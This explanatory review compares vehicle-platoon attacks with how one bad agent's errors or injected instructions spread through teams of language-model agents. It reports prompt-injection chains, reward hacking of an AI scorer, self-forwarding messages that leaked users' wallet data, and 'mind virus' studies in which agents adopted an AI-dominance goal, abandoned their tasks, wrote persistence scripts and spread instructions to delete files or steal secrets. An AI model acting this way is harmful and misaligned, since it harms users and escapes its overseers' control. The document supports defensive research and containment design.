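# Containing one compromised or faulty agent in a network of cooperating AI systems

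## What the problem is, and why vehicle networks are a useful comparison

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages to carry out a task. Developers increasingly have several agents work together, each depending on what the others send. Containment means keeping the harm small when one agent goes wrong, so that few others are affected, each suffers little damage, and recovery is quick. Engineers have worked on a similar problem for about two decades in V2X ("vehicle to everything"), the radio communication that links vehicles to each other and to roadside equipment.

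A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. Suppose the second truck in a platoon of six broadcasts that it is braking sharply while it is actually holding its speed. The trucks behind it brake at once, because the gaps are too short to wait for confirmation. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2018) describes this attack and warns that in the worst case the vehicles collide as they respond to the false message. How far the disturbance travels depends on string stability, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (Li, Darbha and Zhou, 2026) holds that the safety benefits of platooning depend on this property.

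In a team of software agents, one might summarise incoming bug reports, another might turn the summaries into tasks, and a third, which has permission to change the code, might carry out the tasks. If an outsider files a bug report that includes an instruction to add a certain piece of software to the product, the first agent could copy the instruction into its summary, the second could turn it into a task, and the third could install the software. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, describes the same route, in which trusted agents relay outside content to an agent that can write code or send email.

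In both cases the last receiver worked as designed, but it acted on a bad message from a member in good standing.

### What cars and agents send each other

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows the car ahead using on-board sensors. Cooperative ACC (CACC) also uses data received by radio, which lets cars keep shorter gaps. Each car broadcasts a status message several times a second. According to van der Heijden and colleagues, the message contains the car's position, heading, speed, steering wheel angle and size, and most CACC designs add acceleration. Other messages go out only when something happens, such as emergency braking or a traffic jam. Any vehicle in range, typically 100 to 500 metres, can use the data.

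The sender also signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate from an issuing authority confirming that the key belongs to an authorised vehicle. The receiver can therefore check where a message came from without exchanging further messages.

Agents communicate in less uniform ways than cars do. They send each other messages in ordinary language, pass files, delegate tasks, and read and write a shared memory. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that other agents may forward, summarise, amplify or store a message. A sentence in shared memory can mislead an agent that starts work next week, whereas a car's status message is out of date within a second.

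Agents also sign their messages much less often than vehicles do. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), communication between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication, and agents often infer who is speaking from the conversation and from descriptions of each member's role. An attacker can fake both using only text.

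### Faulty, compromised and misaligned agents

A faulty agent makes errors without anyone intending harm, such as inventing a sales figure that the next agent uses in a forecast. A compromised, or hijacked, agent is one that an outsider has taken over or steered. A misaligned agent pursues aims its operators did not intend, with no outsider involved.

The vehicle literature has close counterparts for faulty and compromised agents. Van der Heijden and colleagues distinguish faulty nodes, such as a car with a damaged sensor, from malicious ones, but they want detection to catch both. The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), an industry body of car makers and telecommunications firms, also includes both. Its *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) defines misbehaviour as the "wilful or inadvertent transmission of incorrect data", on the grounds that the net effect is the same whatever the cause. One of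 its examples closely resembles prompt injection. An attacker transmits false satellite positioning signals, changing only what a car reads. The car's software is sound and its owners are honest, but it then signs and broadcasts a false position.

The cause of a bad message hardly matters to a receiver deciding whether to brake, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to repair the system. A faulty agent does not try to evade checks, whereas an attacker can adapt to them. Operators may be able to restore a hijacked agent by deleting the planted text and restarting it. If the unwanted aim comes from the model's training, a restart does not remove it, and every other agent running on that model may share it.

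Most experiments on agent networks test compromised agents. *SoK* gathers work on spreading failures, mostly attacks such as Prompt Infection and Agent Smith, and the survey by Jing and colleagues also emphasizes attacks. Some work examines faulty agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar placed false facts at the start of a chain of agents and found that they became harder to detect after each handoff.

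Evidence is scarcest for misaligned agents. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) examines a malicious member that takes part in a group decision with a hidden objective. A set-up like this can show how an agent with the wrong aims affects a group, but not how often such aims arise unprompted, because the objective is built in.

A small experiment by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, addresses that question more directly. They trained a language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain prompts can manipulate such models. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried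 when told that a human would score them. Nobody had told the model to cheat, but the training documents had described the trick. The model was also small and is now old, so the 4% rate is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this.

### Why a valid signature does not make a message true

An insider is a network member with valid credentials, so its false messages pass every check of origin. A signature proves that the holder of a certain key sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true.

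5GAA gives three ways a properly signed V2X message can be false. A thief may have stolen the key. An attacker may have altered the car's software so that it changes the data before signing. Or a sensor may have failed.

Protecting the key better helps only against theft. Manufacturers can store the key in a tamper-resistant chip that signs messages without releasing it, but, as van der Heijden and colleagues explain, the chip cannot detect whether the car's software manipulated a message before sending it to be signed. Running all of the car's software on trusted hardware would cost much more and slow down updates, and an attacker could still tamper with the sensors. The network can revoke an insider's credentials so that other cars ignore its messages, but only after someone has identified the insider.

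The same limit would apply to agents if developers gave them signatures. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a gate between a group of agents and their tools. The gate is a fixed program that carries out a protected action only if the request comes with a valid signed proof. In a test with one model, a false claim signed by a compromised member could pass because, as the paper puts it, "proof validity is not factual truth". This result follows from how signatures work, so it does not depend much on which model they used.

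An insider can also exaggerate its capabilities, and may then be given work it should not have. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that authentication does not prevent this, because the attacker has a legitimate identity.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey covering robots that run on AI models, calls for a receiver to check who issued a claim, whether that member has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. A signature shows who issued the claim and, with a list of permissions, can help establish authority, but the evidence has to come from another source.

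### Measuring containment

Whether a defence contains a bad member depends on how many other members the harm reaches, how badly it damages each one, and how long the network takes to recover.

Reach is the number of agents affected, or their share of the network. The survey of robot security calls for benchmarks of "infection radius and propagation depth", and both belong here. Depth, the number of handoffs that an error survives, is worth recording separately, because an error that passes through ten agents in a row points to a different weakness from one that ten agents all read in the same poisoned file.

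Damage should be measured in a unit that suits the task. In a platoon, it might be the distance lost between two trucks or the speed at which they collide. Among AI agents, it might be the number of wrong answers, the money spent, or the files deleted. Recovery time runs from the first bad message until the members again behave as they would have without it. For agents, this includes the time spent cleaning the shared memory. Jing and colleagues warn that changes become much harder to undo once they involve shared memory and the connections between agents.

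If the harm reaches *n* members, none of them loses more than *d* per hour, and all have recovered within *T* hours, then the total harm is at most *n* × *d* × *T*. A defence can reduce any one of these factors. The bound suits losses that build up over time, such as wasted work or slow traffic, but not a collision or a leaked password, which nobody can undo. In those cases, a fast response helps only by protecting members that the harm has not yet reached.

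An experiment that reports only reach or only damage can mislead. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents invalid proofs, two language models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but the gate blocked every request. The system's failure rate was therefore about half when measured by reach and zero when measured by damage.

### Where cars and agents differ

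A car can reject some false claims because they are physically impossible, such as a truck jumping fifty metres between two messages. Physics also limits the attacker. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that researchers usually treat the attacker as a node with a limited physical presence, which cannot freely rearrange what each car receives. In a network of AI agents, a document planted in a shared store has no such limit and can reach every agent that opens it.

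Cars also have their own sensors, and 5GAA stresses that radio data is only one input, which a car combines with what those sensors detect. Agents can check some of each other's claims in a similar way. If one agent reports that a program passes its tests, another can run the tests. But if the first agent reports that the legal department has approved a contract, the receiving agent may have nothing to compare that report with.

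The form of the messages matters at least as much. A status message has fixed fields, and the receiving car's control program determines how the car responds to them. A false speed can cause a wrong reaction, but it cannot give the car a new destination. A sentence sent to an AI agent can give it a new goal, because the agent receives facts and instructions through the same channel.

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, and so to share weaknesses and fail together. Cars share parts and software too, so agents differ from them in degree, but this overlap weakens any defence that relies on one agent to catch another's mistake.

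*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical methods for tolerating arbitrary failures assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, whereas language models' outputs vary and their reasoning is opaque. The main difficulty is that two healthy agents can give different answers to the same question, so a disagreement does not show that either is compromised or faulty.

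Software agents at least have more time to respond than a platoon of vehicles, which has a fraction of a second. A team of agents can often stop, ask a person, or go back to a saved copy of its work.

### An analogy to be tested

Given these differences, vehicle networks are only an analogy for AI agents, and each mechanism needs its own test. Few authors draw the analogy explicitly, and those who come close write mostly about machines that move. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that their methods could transfer to other systems in which computers sense and control physical processes, but doubt that they would suit ordinary computer networks, where much of the traffic is encrypted and formats vary widely. A team of software agents falls between these two cases because its members can read what they receive, but the content is as varied as language.

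*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of traffic driven by language models, takes the comparison furthest. It finds that small differences between the models' outputs can grow until the whole flow becomes unstable, and it extends this finding to warehouse robots, drone swarms and manufacturing. The finding applies only where the models' output feeds into continuous physical motion, which excludes the bug-report team, and the mechanism it describes is specific to members arranged in a line.

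Hammond and colleagues, in one of the broadest accounts of multi-agent risk, draw comparisons with power grid blackouts, computer worms and the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Only one of their thirteen case studies concerns driving. In it, one model trained on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without that training. Both models followed the rules they had learned, so the failures came from incompatible conventions and there was no compromised or faulty agent to contain. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) proposes modelling agent security on the defences of human societies instead.

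Vehicle-network research also borrows from work on multi-agent systems. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) takes a multi-agent approach to protecting V2X networks. *SafeCoop* (2025) combines the two fields by testing attacks and defences on language-model agents that drive cooperatively in a simulator and exchange messages in natural language. These agents' messages are as open-ended as a software team's, but their claims are still about a road that other cars can observe.

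## How one vehicle's disturbance grows along a platoon

A disturbance can grow along a line of vehicles without any attacker. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove round a circular track. Traffic flowed evenly at first and nothing blocked the road, but small variations in driving produced a jam. When each driver brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, the disturbance grows from car to car until someone has to stop.

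In a platoon, a control program does the braking, so engineers can calculate beforehand whether a disturbance will grow. The calculation is the same whether the first car is faulty, hijacked or badly driven.

### The gain at each link

Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, use a simple rule for a car that relies on its own sensors:

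acceleration = k × (gap − target gap) + c × (speed of car ahead − own speed) − kh × (own speed − platoon speed)

The rule has three settings:

- *k* is how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap. With *k* = 1, a gap one metre too long makes the car accelerate by 1 m/s².
- *c* is how strongly it responds to a difference in speed between itself and the car ahead.
- *h*, in seconds, is how much extra room it leaves when it goes faster than the agreed platoon speed. With *h* = 1, each extra metre per second adds one metre to the gap it aims for.

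Now suppose that every car has an ideal position, the place where it would be if the whole platoon drove at exactly the agreed speed and spacing. A car's deviation is its distance from that place. The rule above fixes the ratio between one car's deviation and that of the car ahead:

G(s) = (cs + k) / (s² + (c + hk)s + k)

Multiplying a deviation by *s* gives its rate of change, which is a speed, and multiplying it by *s*² gives an acceleration. The numerator contains the follower's response to the car ahead, to its position through *k* and to its speed through *c*. The denominator contains the follower's own motion and the terms that resist it.

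To find the response to a regular back-and-forth swing, engineers replace *s* with jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. The size of G, called the gain, is then the follower's swing divided by the swing of the car ahead. Lyons and colleagues call a platoon string stable if the gain stays below 1 at every frequency. The condition has to cover every frequency because a tap on the brakes contains many of them, and any that grow will dominate further back.

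With *k* = 1, *c* = 1 and a frequency of 1 radian per second (one full swing about every six seconds), the top of the fraction is 1 + j, whose size is √2, or about 1.41. The bottom is (1 + *h*)j, whose size is 1 + *h*. With *h* = 0 the gain is 1.41, so each car swings 41% further than the one in front. If the lead car swings by 1 metre, the seventh follower swings by 1.41⁷, or about 11 metres. With *h* = 1 the gain is 0.71, and the same 1-metre swing by the lead car shrinks to about 0.09 metres at the seventh follower.

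The formula implies that the gain stays below 1 at every frequency only if *h*²*k* + 2*hc* is at least 2. Korbmacher and colleagues give an equivalent condition for a wider family of car-following models. With *k* and *c* both at 1, *h* must be at least 0.73 seconds. With *h* = 0, the left side is zero, so no choice of *k* and *c* meets the condition. A platoon therefore cannot hold a fixed distance using only sensors pointed at the car ahead, as researchers established in the mid-1990s. Delay makes the requirement harder to meet. For one spacing rule with a built-in delay, *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) proves that the platoon is string stable only if the time gap is at least twice the delay, whatever the controller's other settings.

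The formula also assumes that a car can brake as hard as its controller orders. Once two cars are both braking at their limit, the one behind keeps whatever extra speed it had, and the gap closes until one of them stops or they collide. Lyons and colleagues show that a string-stable platoon can still crash this way, so they set separate limits to prevent it.

### Why platoons use radio

Leaving more room between vehicles is a simple way to achieve string stability, but it works against the main purpose of a platoon, which is to drive close together. Lyons and colleagues put the largest fuel savings at gaps of around 5 to 10 metres. At motorway speed, a car covers that distance in well under half a second.

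Radio eases this conflict. A car with only sensors can't react until the gap or the speed difference has changed, but a car that receives its predecessor's acceleration by radio can start braking at almost the same moment. Korbmacher and colleagues report a test in which communication cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds, from the 1.1 to 2.2 seconds typical of ACC. In another test, a platoon of four real cars was string unstable under ACC but string stable under CACC.

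Commercial ACC performs worse than the theory shows is possible. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. For each model they estimated *k*, *c*, *h* and a sensor delay at the shortest and longest following-distance settings. Every model was string unstable at both settings. One model at its shortest setting had a *k* of 0.052, a *c* of 0.338 and an *h* of 0.82. Even without the delay, those values bring the left side of the condition above to only 0.59, where string stability needs 2, and none of the other models reaches 1 at either setting.

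They then put seven cars of that model behind a lead car, all at 50 mph, and had the lead car slow to 44. Each follower braked harder than the one before. By the last car, the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, which took the car below the minimum speed for its ACC and returned control to the driver. That growth requires an average gain of only about 1.23 per car. An attacker at the front of such a line could therefore cause an emergency at the back with a slowdown small enough to pass for ordinary driving.

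Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth and comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. Another set of tests they review found that longer time gaps did bring string stability, but the seven models in Gunter's test were unstable even at their longest setting.

### What false data does to three controllers

Radio makes short gaps possible, but it also gives an insider a new way to move other cars. To measure the effect, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, simulated platoons of eight vehicles with vehicle 3 as the attacker. The leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down around a target speed of between 50 and 150 km/h. They tested three controllers, which differ in what they listen to:

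- The constant-spacing controller keeps a fixed distance of 5 to 20 metres. It measures the gap with its own sensors and receives speed and acceleration by radio from the car ahead and from the leader.
- The Ploeg controller, named after its lead designer, leaves a gap that grows with speed. It takes only the acceleration of the car ahead from the radio, and estimates that value if messages stop arriving.
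- The consensus controller, as the study describes it, uses the position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle in the platoon, including those behind, and leaves larger gaps.

The researchers jammed all radio messages in some runs. In others, vehicle 3 broadcast a false speed, a false acceleration, or a false position that drifted steadily away from the true one.

| Attack | Constant-spacing | Ploeg | Consensus |
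|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Crashes, with a window of at least two seconds in which to start the attack | Some crashes | Crashes only if the jamming starts late |
| False position | No crash | No crash | Crashes at 2 to 9 m/s |
| False speed | Crashes, worst at low platoon speeds | No crash | No crash |
| False acceleration | Crashes in almost all cases | Crashes in almost all cases | No crash, slightly larger gap errors |

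The table gives impact speeds, the difference in speed between the two cars when they hit. 2 to 9 m/s is about 7 to 32 km/h. For false positions, the impact speed depended on how fast the claimed position drifted and hardly at all on the platoon's speed.

Each controller was harmed by false values in the data it used. False speeds did not affect the Ploeg controller because it measures speed with its own radar. False positions did not affect the two controllers that measure the gap themselves, but they caused crashes with the one that received positions by radio. The consensus controller used data from the most vehicles and tolerated false accelerations of up to −30 m/s², roughly three times what good brakes can achieve. Yet every false position that affected it caused a crash, so using data from more vehicles did not protect it when one vehicle's false position fed directly into its calculation.

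These crashes are consistent with earlier work showing that all three controllers are string stable, because string stability describes how a car responds to the real movement of the car ahead. A false message is a separate input that the gain G does not cover. It first makes the receiving car move wrongly, by an amount that depends on how the car's controller uses the data. That wrong movement is real, so it then passes down the line with whatever gain the later cars have.

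The simulations mostly measured the first stage because the simulator could not model pile-ups reliably, so the researchers recorded only the first collision in each run. One result under jamming shows harm further back. Car 4 ran into the attacker with gaps of up to 13 metres, but in one case with gaps of 20 metres, car 4 avoided the attacker and car 5 then hit car 4.

An earlier simulation, in *Security vulnerabilities of connected vehicle streams and their impact on cooperative driving* (Amoozadeh, Raghuramu and colleagues, 2015), shows the growth more directly. Ten CACC cars followed each other smoothly until a roadside attacker with valid credentials began picking up their messages and rebroadcasting them, altered to show an acceleration of 6 m/s². The speed changes then grew from one car to the next. Several cars probably received false data directly from the attacker, so the growth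 likely reflects both that data and the disturbance passed down from the cars ahead.

### What a second study changed

In 2017, Van der Heijden and colleagues deliberately used crude attacks to find the worst possible damage. They expected simple plausibility checks to catch most of the false values, and suggested that a cleverer attacker would falsify several fields at once so that the values agreed with each other.

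Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues (2022), in *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons*, tested that idea in simulated platoons of six cars. They added realistic sensor errors and a fourth controller, and placed the attacker either first or third in the platoon. When the attacker falsified one field at a time, much of the earlier pattern held. Plain false positions again caused crashes only under the consensus controller, and false acceleration again caused none. False speed never affected the Ploeg controller.

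The pattern did not hold when the attacker shifted its claimed position in small steps and adjusted its speed and acceleration to match. All four controllers crashed in at least some runs, including Ploeg's, which had been unharmed by a false position or a false speed alone. The consensus controller crashed under this attack only when the attacker was the leader. A controller that ignores one field can still be vulnerable to false values in another, and false values are harder to reject when they are consistent with each other.

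The two studies disagree about why the consensus controller tolerates false acceleration. Van der Heijden and colleagues thought it was probably because each car takes all the others into account. Kalogiannis and colleagues describe the same controller as using only the position and speed that the leader sends by radio. If so, false acceleration had no effect because the controller never used it. But that description fits poorly with their finding that false positions caused crashes under this controller even when an ordinary follower sent them. Both studies found the tolerance, but it is weak evidence that using data from more members makes a system safer.

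The timing of an attack also affected whether it caused a crash. Kalogiannis and colleagues had some attackers wait until another car was joining the middle of the platoon, when gaps are wide and cars are changing speed to close them. When a malicious leader sent matched false values during a join, cars crashed under all four controllers, at impact speeds of roughly 18 to 58 km/h. Plain false acceleration, which had not caused a crash under the fourth controller in steady driving, did cause one during a join.

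### The trouble with falling back on sensors

When radio becomes unreliable, cars can switch to ACC, which does not need it. In the simulation by Amoozadeh and colleagues, the cars avoided a crash under jamming by switching to ACC and widening their gaps from 16 to 26 metres. Van der Heijden and colleagues also recommend an eventual switch to ACC, because the Ploeg controller's estimates of the missing accelerations get worse the longer the jamming lasts. In their simulations, cars using that controller still had some accidents.

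Tests by Gunter and colleagues two years later complicate this advice. Switching to ACC removes the false messages, but it also removes string stability if the ACC behaves like the commercial systems they tested. An attacker could then still tap the brakes, and the platoon would amplify the disturbance. Wider gaps give each car more time to respond, but they do not bring the gain below 1 unless the controller also responds differently.

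### One car can do harm with no false message

One vehicle can destabilise a platoon purely by the way it moves, without sending any messages. *Security of Vehicular Platooning* (Dadras, 2019) gives a fuller account of this result, which Dadras first published with Gerdes and Sharma in 2015. In the simulated platoon, each car keeps its place by sensing the cars directly ahead and behind, without radio. The attacker changes how its own car reacts to its neighbours and moves so that the other cars brake and accelerate harder with each swing, although they are all following their control rules correctly.

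Since each car also responds to the one behind it, the disturbance can travel forwards. Dadras gives the example of an attacker at the back who wants to hit the leader. The attacker could accelerate and push the other cars into the leader. If the attacker builds up the swings first, the cars in between can hit the leader at an average relative speed up to 60% higher, and with 160% more energy, than if the attacker had just accelerated. Dadras finds similar unstable behaviour with a controller that responds only to the car ahead.

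The result also weakens a standard safety argument. In a platoon of identical cars that all follow the shared rule, string stability guarantees ordinary stability, meaning that the whole platoon settles down after a disturbance. Dadras shows that this guarantee no longer holds once one car departs from the rule. The platoon can then have either property without the other, so designers who check only one may miss an attack on the other.

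This attack would get past any defence that checks only for false statements, because every sensor reading of the attacking car is correct. A detector would have to recognise a harmful pattern of movement, and until it does, the other cars' safety depends on how they respond.

### How much of this happens on real roads

Researchers have used real cars to test how ordinary disturbances grow, but the attacks described so far took place in simulators. Lyons and colleagues sent false acceleration data to four small, physical car-like robots to test a controller that limits how much radio data can influence a vehicle. Attack research has also turned to subtler aims than causing a crash. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) studies an attacker who secretly makes a platoon follow the attacker's movements instead of the leader's, and works out which communication links or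 vehicles the attacker would have to compromise.

Simulations can err in either direction. When Gunter and colleagues simulated their eight-car test with the values they had estimated, the last car slowed less than it did on the road and its ACC would have stayed on, so the model underestimated how much the line amplified the disturbance. But their simulations also left out automatic emergency braking, which real cars have and which could prevent some of the collisions. The impact speeds from simulated attacks are therefore best used to compare controllers, not to forecast real crashes.

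The platoons these attacks target are also still rare. Korbmacher and colleagues consider CACC the most effective way to achieve string stability in theory, but doubt it will be widespread soon because it would need new infrastructure and regulation.

### Each receiver matters as much as the sender

When each car responds only to the car ahead, the bad car sets only the size of the initial deviation. The last car's deviation is that initial deviation multiplied by the gain of every car in between. This calculation depends less on the particular controller than the rest of this work does.

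In the worked example, seven followers with a gain of 1.41 turned a swing of 1 metre into 11 metres. If three of them had used *h* = 1, which gives a gain of 0.71, the last car would have swung by only 1.4 metres. Halving the attacker's first movement would halve the last car's swing. Cutting every follower's gain by a tenth would reduce the swing slightly more than that over seven cars, and by more still over a longer line.

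Tests on real cars show the same effect. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which 21 cars drove on a circular track and the usual stop-and-go waves formed. When one car switched on a controller that kept a long time gap, traffic became noticeably smoother, although the other 20 drivers had changed nothing. In related work, *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* finds that the followers' control rule can itself restrict which hidden attacks are possible. How far one member's bad behaviour spreads depends on the gain at each link, so designers can contain it by changing how the other members respond, even before anyone has identified the bad one.

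## How errors and instructions spread from agent to agent

Engineers can calculate a platoon's gain from its control rule, but no formula predicts how a language model will respond to text from another agent. Researchers have to measure the response, usually by planting a sentence in one agent and counting how many others take it up.

An agent may obey an instruction and forward it to others, or save it in a file that agents later trust. It may also state something false, which other agents use in their own work until they all seem to agree on it.

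### Messages that agents obey and forward

An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads it. It spreads to other agents only if the injected text also gets that agent to send it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed an early example, in which a malicious prompt passed among cooperating agents without further help from the attacker.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an April 2026 test of the same effect on a live platform inside the company. More than 100 agents used the platform, each acting for a human user. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods, and they had built up weeks of conversation before the test. The platform already had some protections. It made agents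 wait half an hour between posts, limited how often they could use their tools, and took some tools away from agents with poor reputation scores.

The testers sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. That agent disclosed private data from its user's wallet, chose another agent from the directory and forwarded the message, and every agent that received it did the same. After reaching all six, the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. In total, the agents made more than 100 model calls at their users' expense.

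The testers did nothing after the first message, and each agent chose the next target itself. No agent broke the chain, and the loop ended only because the agents reached their fixed action limits. The test used one message in one small group, so it shows that such a chain can run to completion, but not how often it would. In other tests on the same platform, attackers posed as several agents at once, started a smear campaign, and extracted private data through an intermediary.

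### Ideas that spread through a team of coding agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured spread under more controlled conditions. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes any agent adopting it to pass it on. It may also change the agent's behavior in other ways.

In the first experiment, six agents worked through a shared list of coding tasks in a common workspace. They could message each other, and each ran for 30 turns. The researchers gave one agent a belief to spread and removed all its tools except direct messages. In one topology, this agent could message all the others. In the other, it could message only one, so it had to persuade that agent before the belief could spread to the rest.

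Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were harmful ones, that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans. The researchers used an automated search to refine the infected agent's instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. The results therefore show how unusually contagious material spreads, rather than the ideas agents normally exchange.

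The researchers judged infection by a memory file that each agent kept. At the end of a run, they told the agents that their context was about to be erased and gave them one last turn to save what mattered. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, given to files that clearly argued for the belief, counted as an infection. This standard excludes agents that merely discussed the belief, but it can also miss some that adopted it. DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to its memory in the test on AI welfare, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability rather than resistance.

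Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The harmless beliefs spread on every model tested, with an exception on DeepSeek V3.2. Infection rates were low when the first agent could reach only one other agent, because the belief usually failed to pass at the second handoff.

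Agents that adopted a belief also changed what they did. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began a software project to translate whale calls. In a run with the belief in AI dominance, Gemini 3 Flash agents dropped their coding tasks and wrote scripts to keep the text in place and copy it into other files. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted the test. Agents much more often discussed converting or shutting out agents that had not adopted the belief, and some of these conversations were between two agents that had both started out clean.

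### Files and memories that later readers trust

Many agents lose the conversation when a session ends and start the next session by reading their saved notes. If the notes contain a planted instruction, the agent may mistake it for its own earlier decision. An instruction can also spread without an agent choosing to copy it. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe *Prompt Infection* and similar attacks as relying on shared memory that automatically stores incoming text word for word.

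Their second experiment tested whether agents would save and pass on such text by choice. The researchers connected two agents at a time, each with its own isolated computer, and gave each ten turns. They then erased the conversation but kept the files. One file held the agent's standing instructions. The system loaded it at the start of every session, and the agent could edit it. The researchers borrowed this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. They went on to pair infected agents with new ones, for up to ten handoffs.

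Beliefs tended to change as they passed from agent to agent. A call for AI rights turned into a general promise to treat other agents as real. A claim about American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. These altered messages kept spreading as readily as before but no longer carried the original belief. The researchers searched further and found versions that stayed mostly intact over ten handoffs. However, no harmful belief spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

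Instructions to perform an action persisted better across handoffs. Four of them spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: to write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency into a file, secretly alter the labelling of code, delete a user's files, or install software from an unknown source. Their infection rate dropped slightly at the second handoff and then stayed roughly constant. A fifth instruction, to steal secrets, never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 but sometimes spread on Gemini 3 Flash.

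How well an instruction spread depended heavily on where the infected agent kept it:

| Where the infected agent kept the instruction | Share of later infected agents | Passed on | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, written by the researchers (first agent only) | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, saved by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
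| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An instruction in an ordinary file spread less than a third as often as one in an agent's standing instructions, mostly because the infected agent never mentioned it to the next agent. Developers could therefore block the most effective route by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions, without needing to recognise any particular attack.

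Models also differed in their resistance to this instruction, but in a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it even when the researchers wrote it directly into the model's standing instructions. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were otherwise blank. The belief in AI dominance had not spread among GPT-5.4 agents, but they were about as susceptible to this instruction as agents running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model that rejects an openly harmful belief may still pass on an instruction that looks useful.

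Idle agents and agents with no defined role were the easiest to infect. Having tasks to do reduced the spread, but mainly because infected agents worked on those tasks and didn't pass the instruction on. When the researchers told agents they were on a social network, the agents trusted the messages less and infection rates fell substantially.

### What a short warning can stop

The most effective defence in the study was one paragraph added to the agents' standing instructions. It described mind viruses and told agents not to comply when asked to do something and pass it on. With this paragraph in place, the four action instructions stopped spreading completely.

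The researchers then searched again for messages that could overcome the warning. Over 15 generations, they tried more than 150 candidates on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one handoff. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the instruction from its own files.

Microsoft Research saw a weaker version of this effect without planning a warning. A few agents on its platform began posting about suspicious content, and one wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, which suggests that warnings can spread through the same channels as harmful instructions.

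The warning paragraph works because it describes a recognisable sign, a request to pass something on. Every successful message the search produced openly contained this request. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated message might get past the warning. An error made in good faith contains no such request, so this kind of warning gives an agent no reason to reject it.

### Errors that harden into agreement

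Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a false statement spreads when it is an ordinary part of the agents' work. They gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a different data source. They counted another agent as affected only if its output repeated the notice as true or relied on it, so an agent that mentioned the notice to reject it did not count.

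The teams had three or four agents and ran on six widely used frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. Every agent ended up affected on five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did on the sixth, LangChain. Several teams included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the error.

A reviewer can miss such an error even when it does its job. Suppose the first agent bases a plan on the outdated source, the second designs a program around the plan, and the third writes the code. The reviewer compares the code with the design and the plan and finds that all three agree, but all three rely on the same outdated source. This fits Singh and Pawar's finding that false facts become harder to detect after each handoff.

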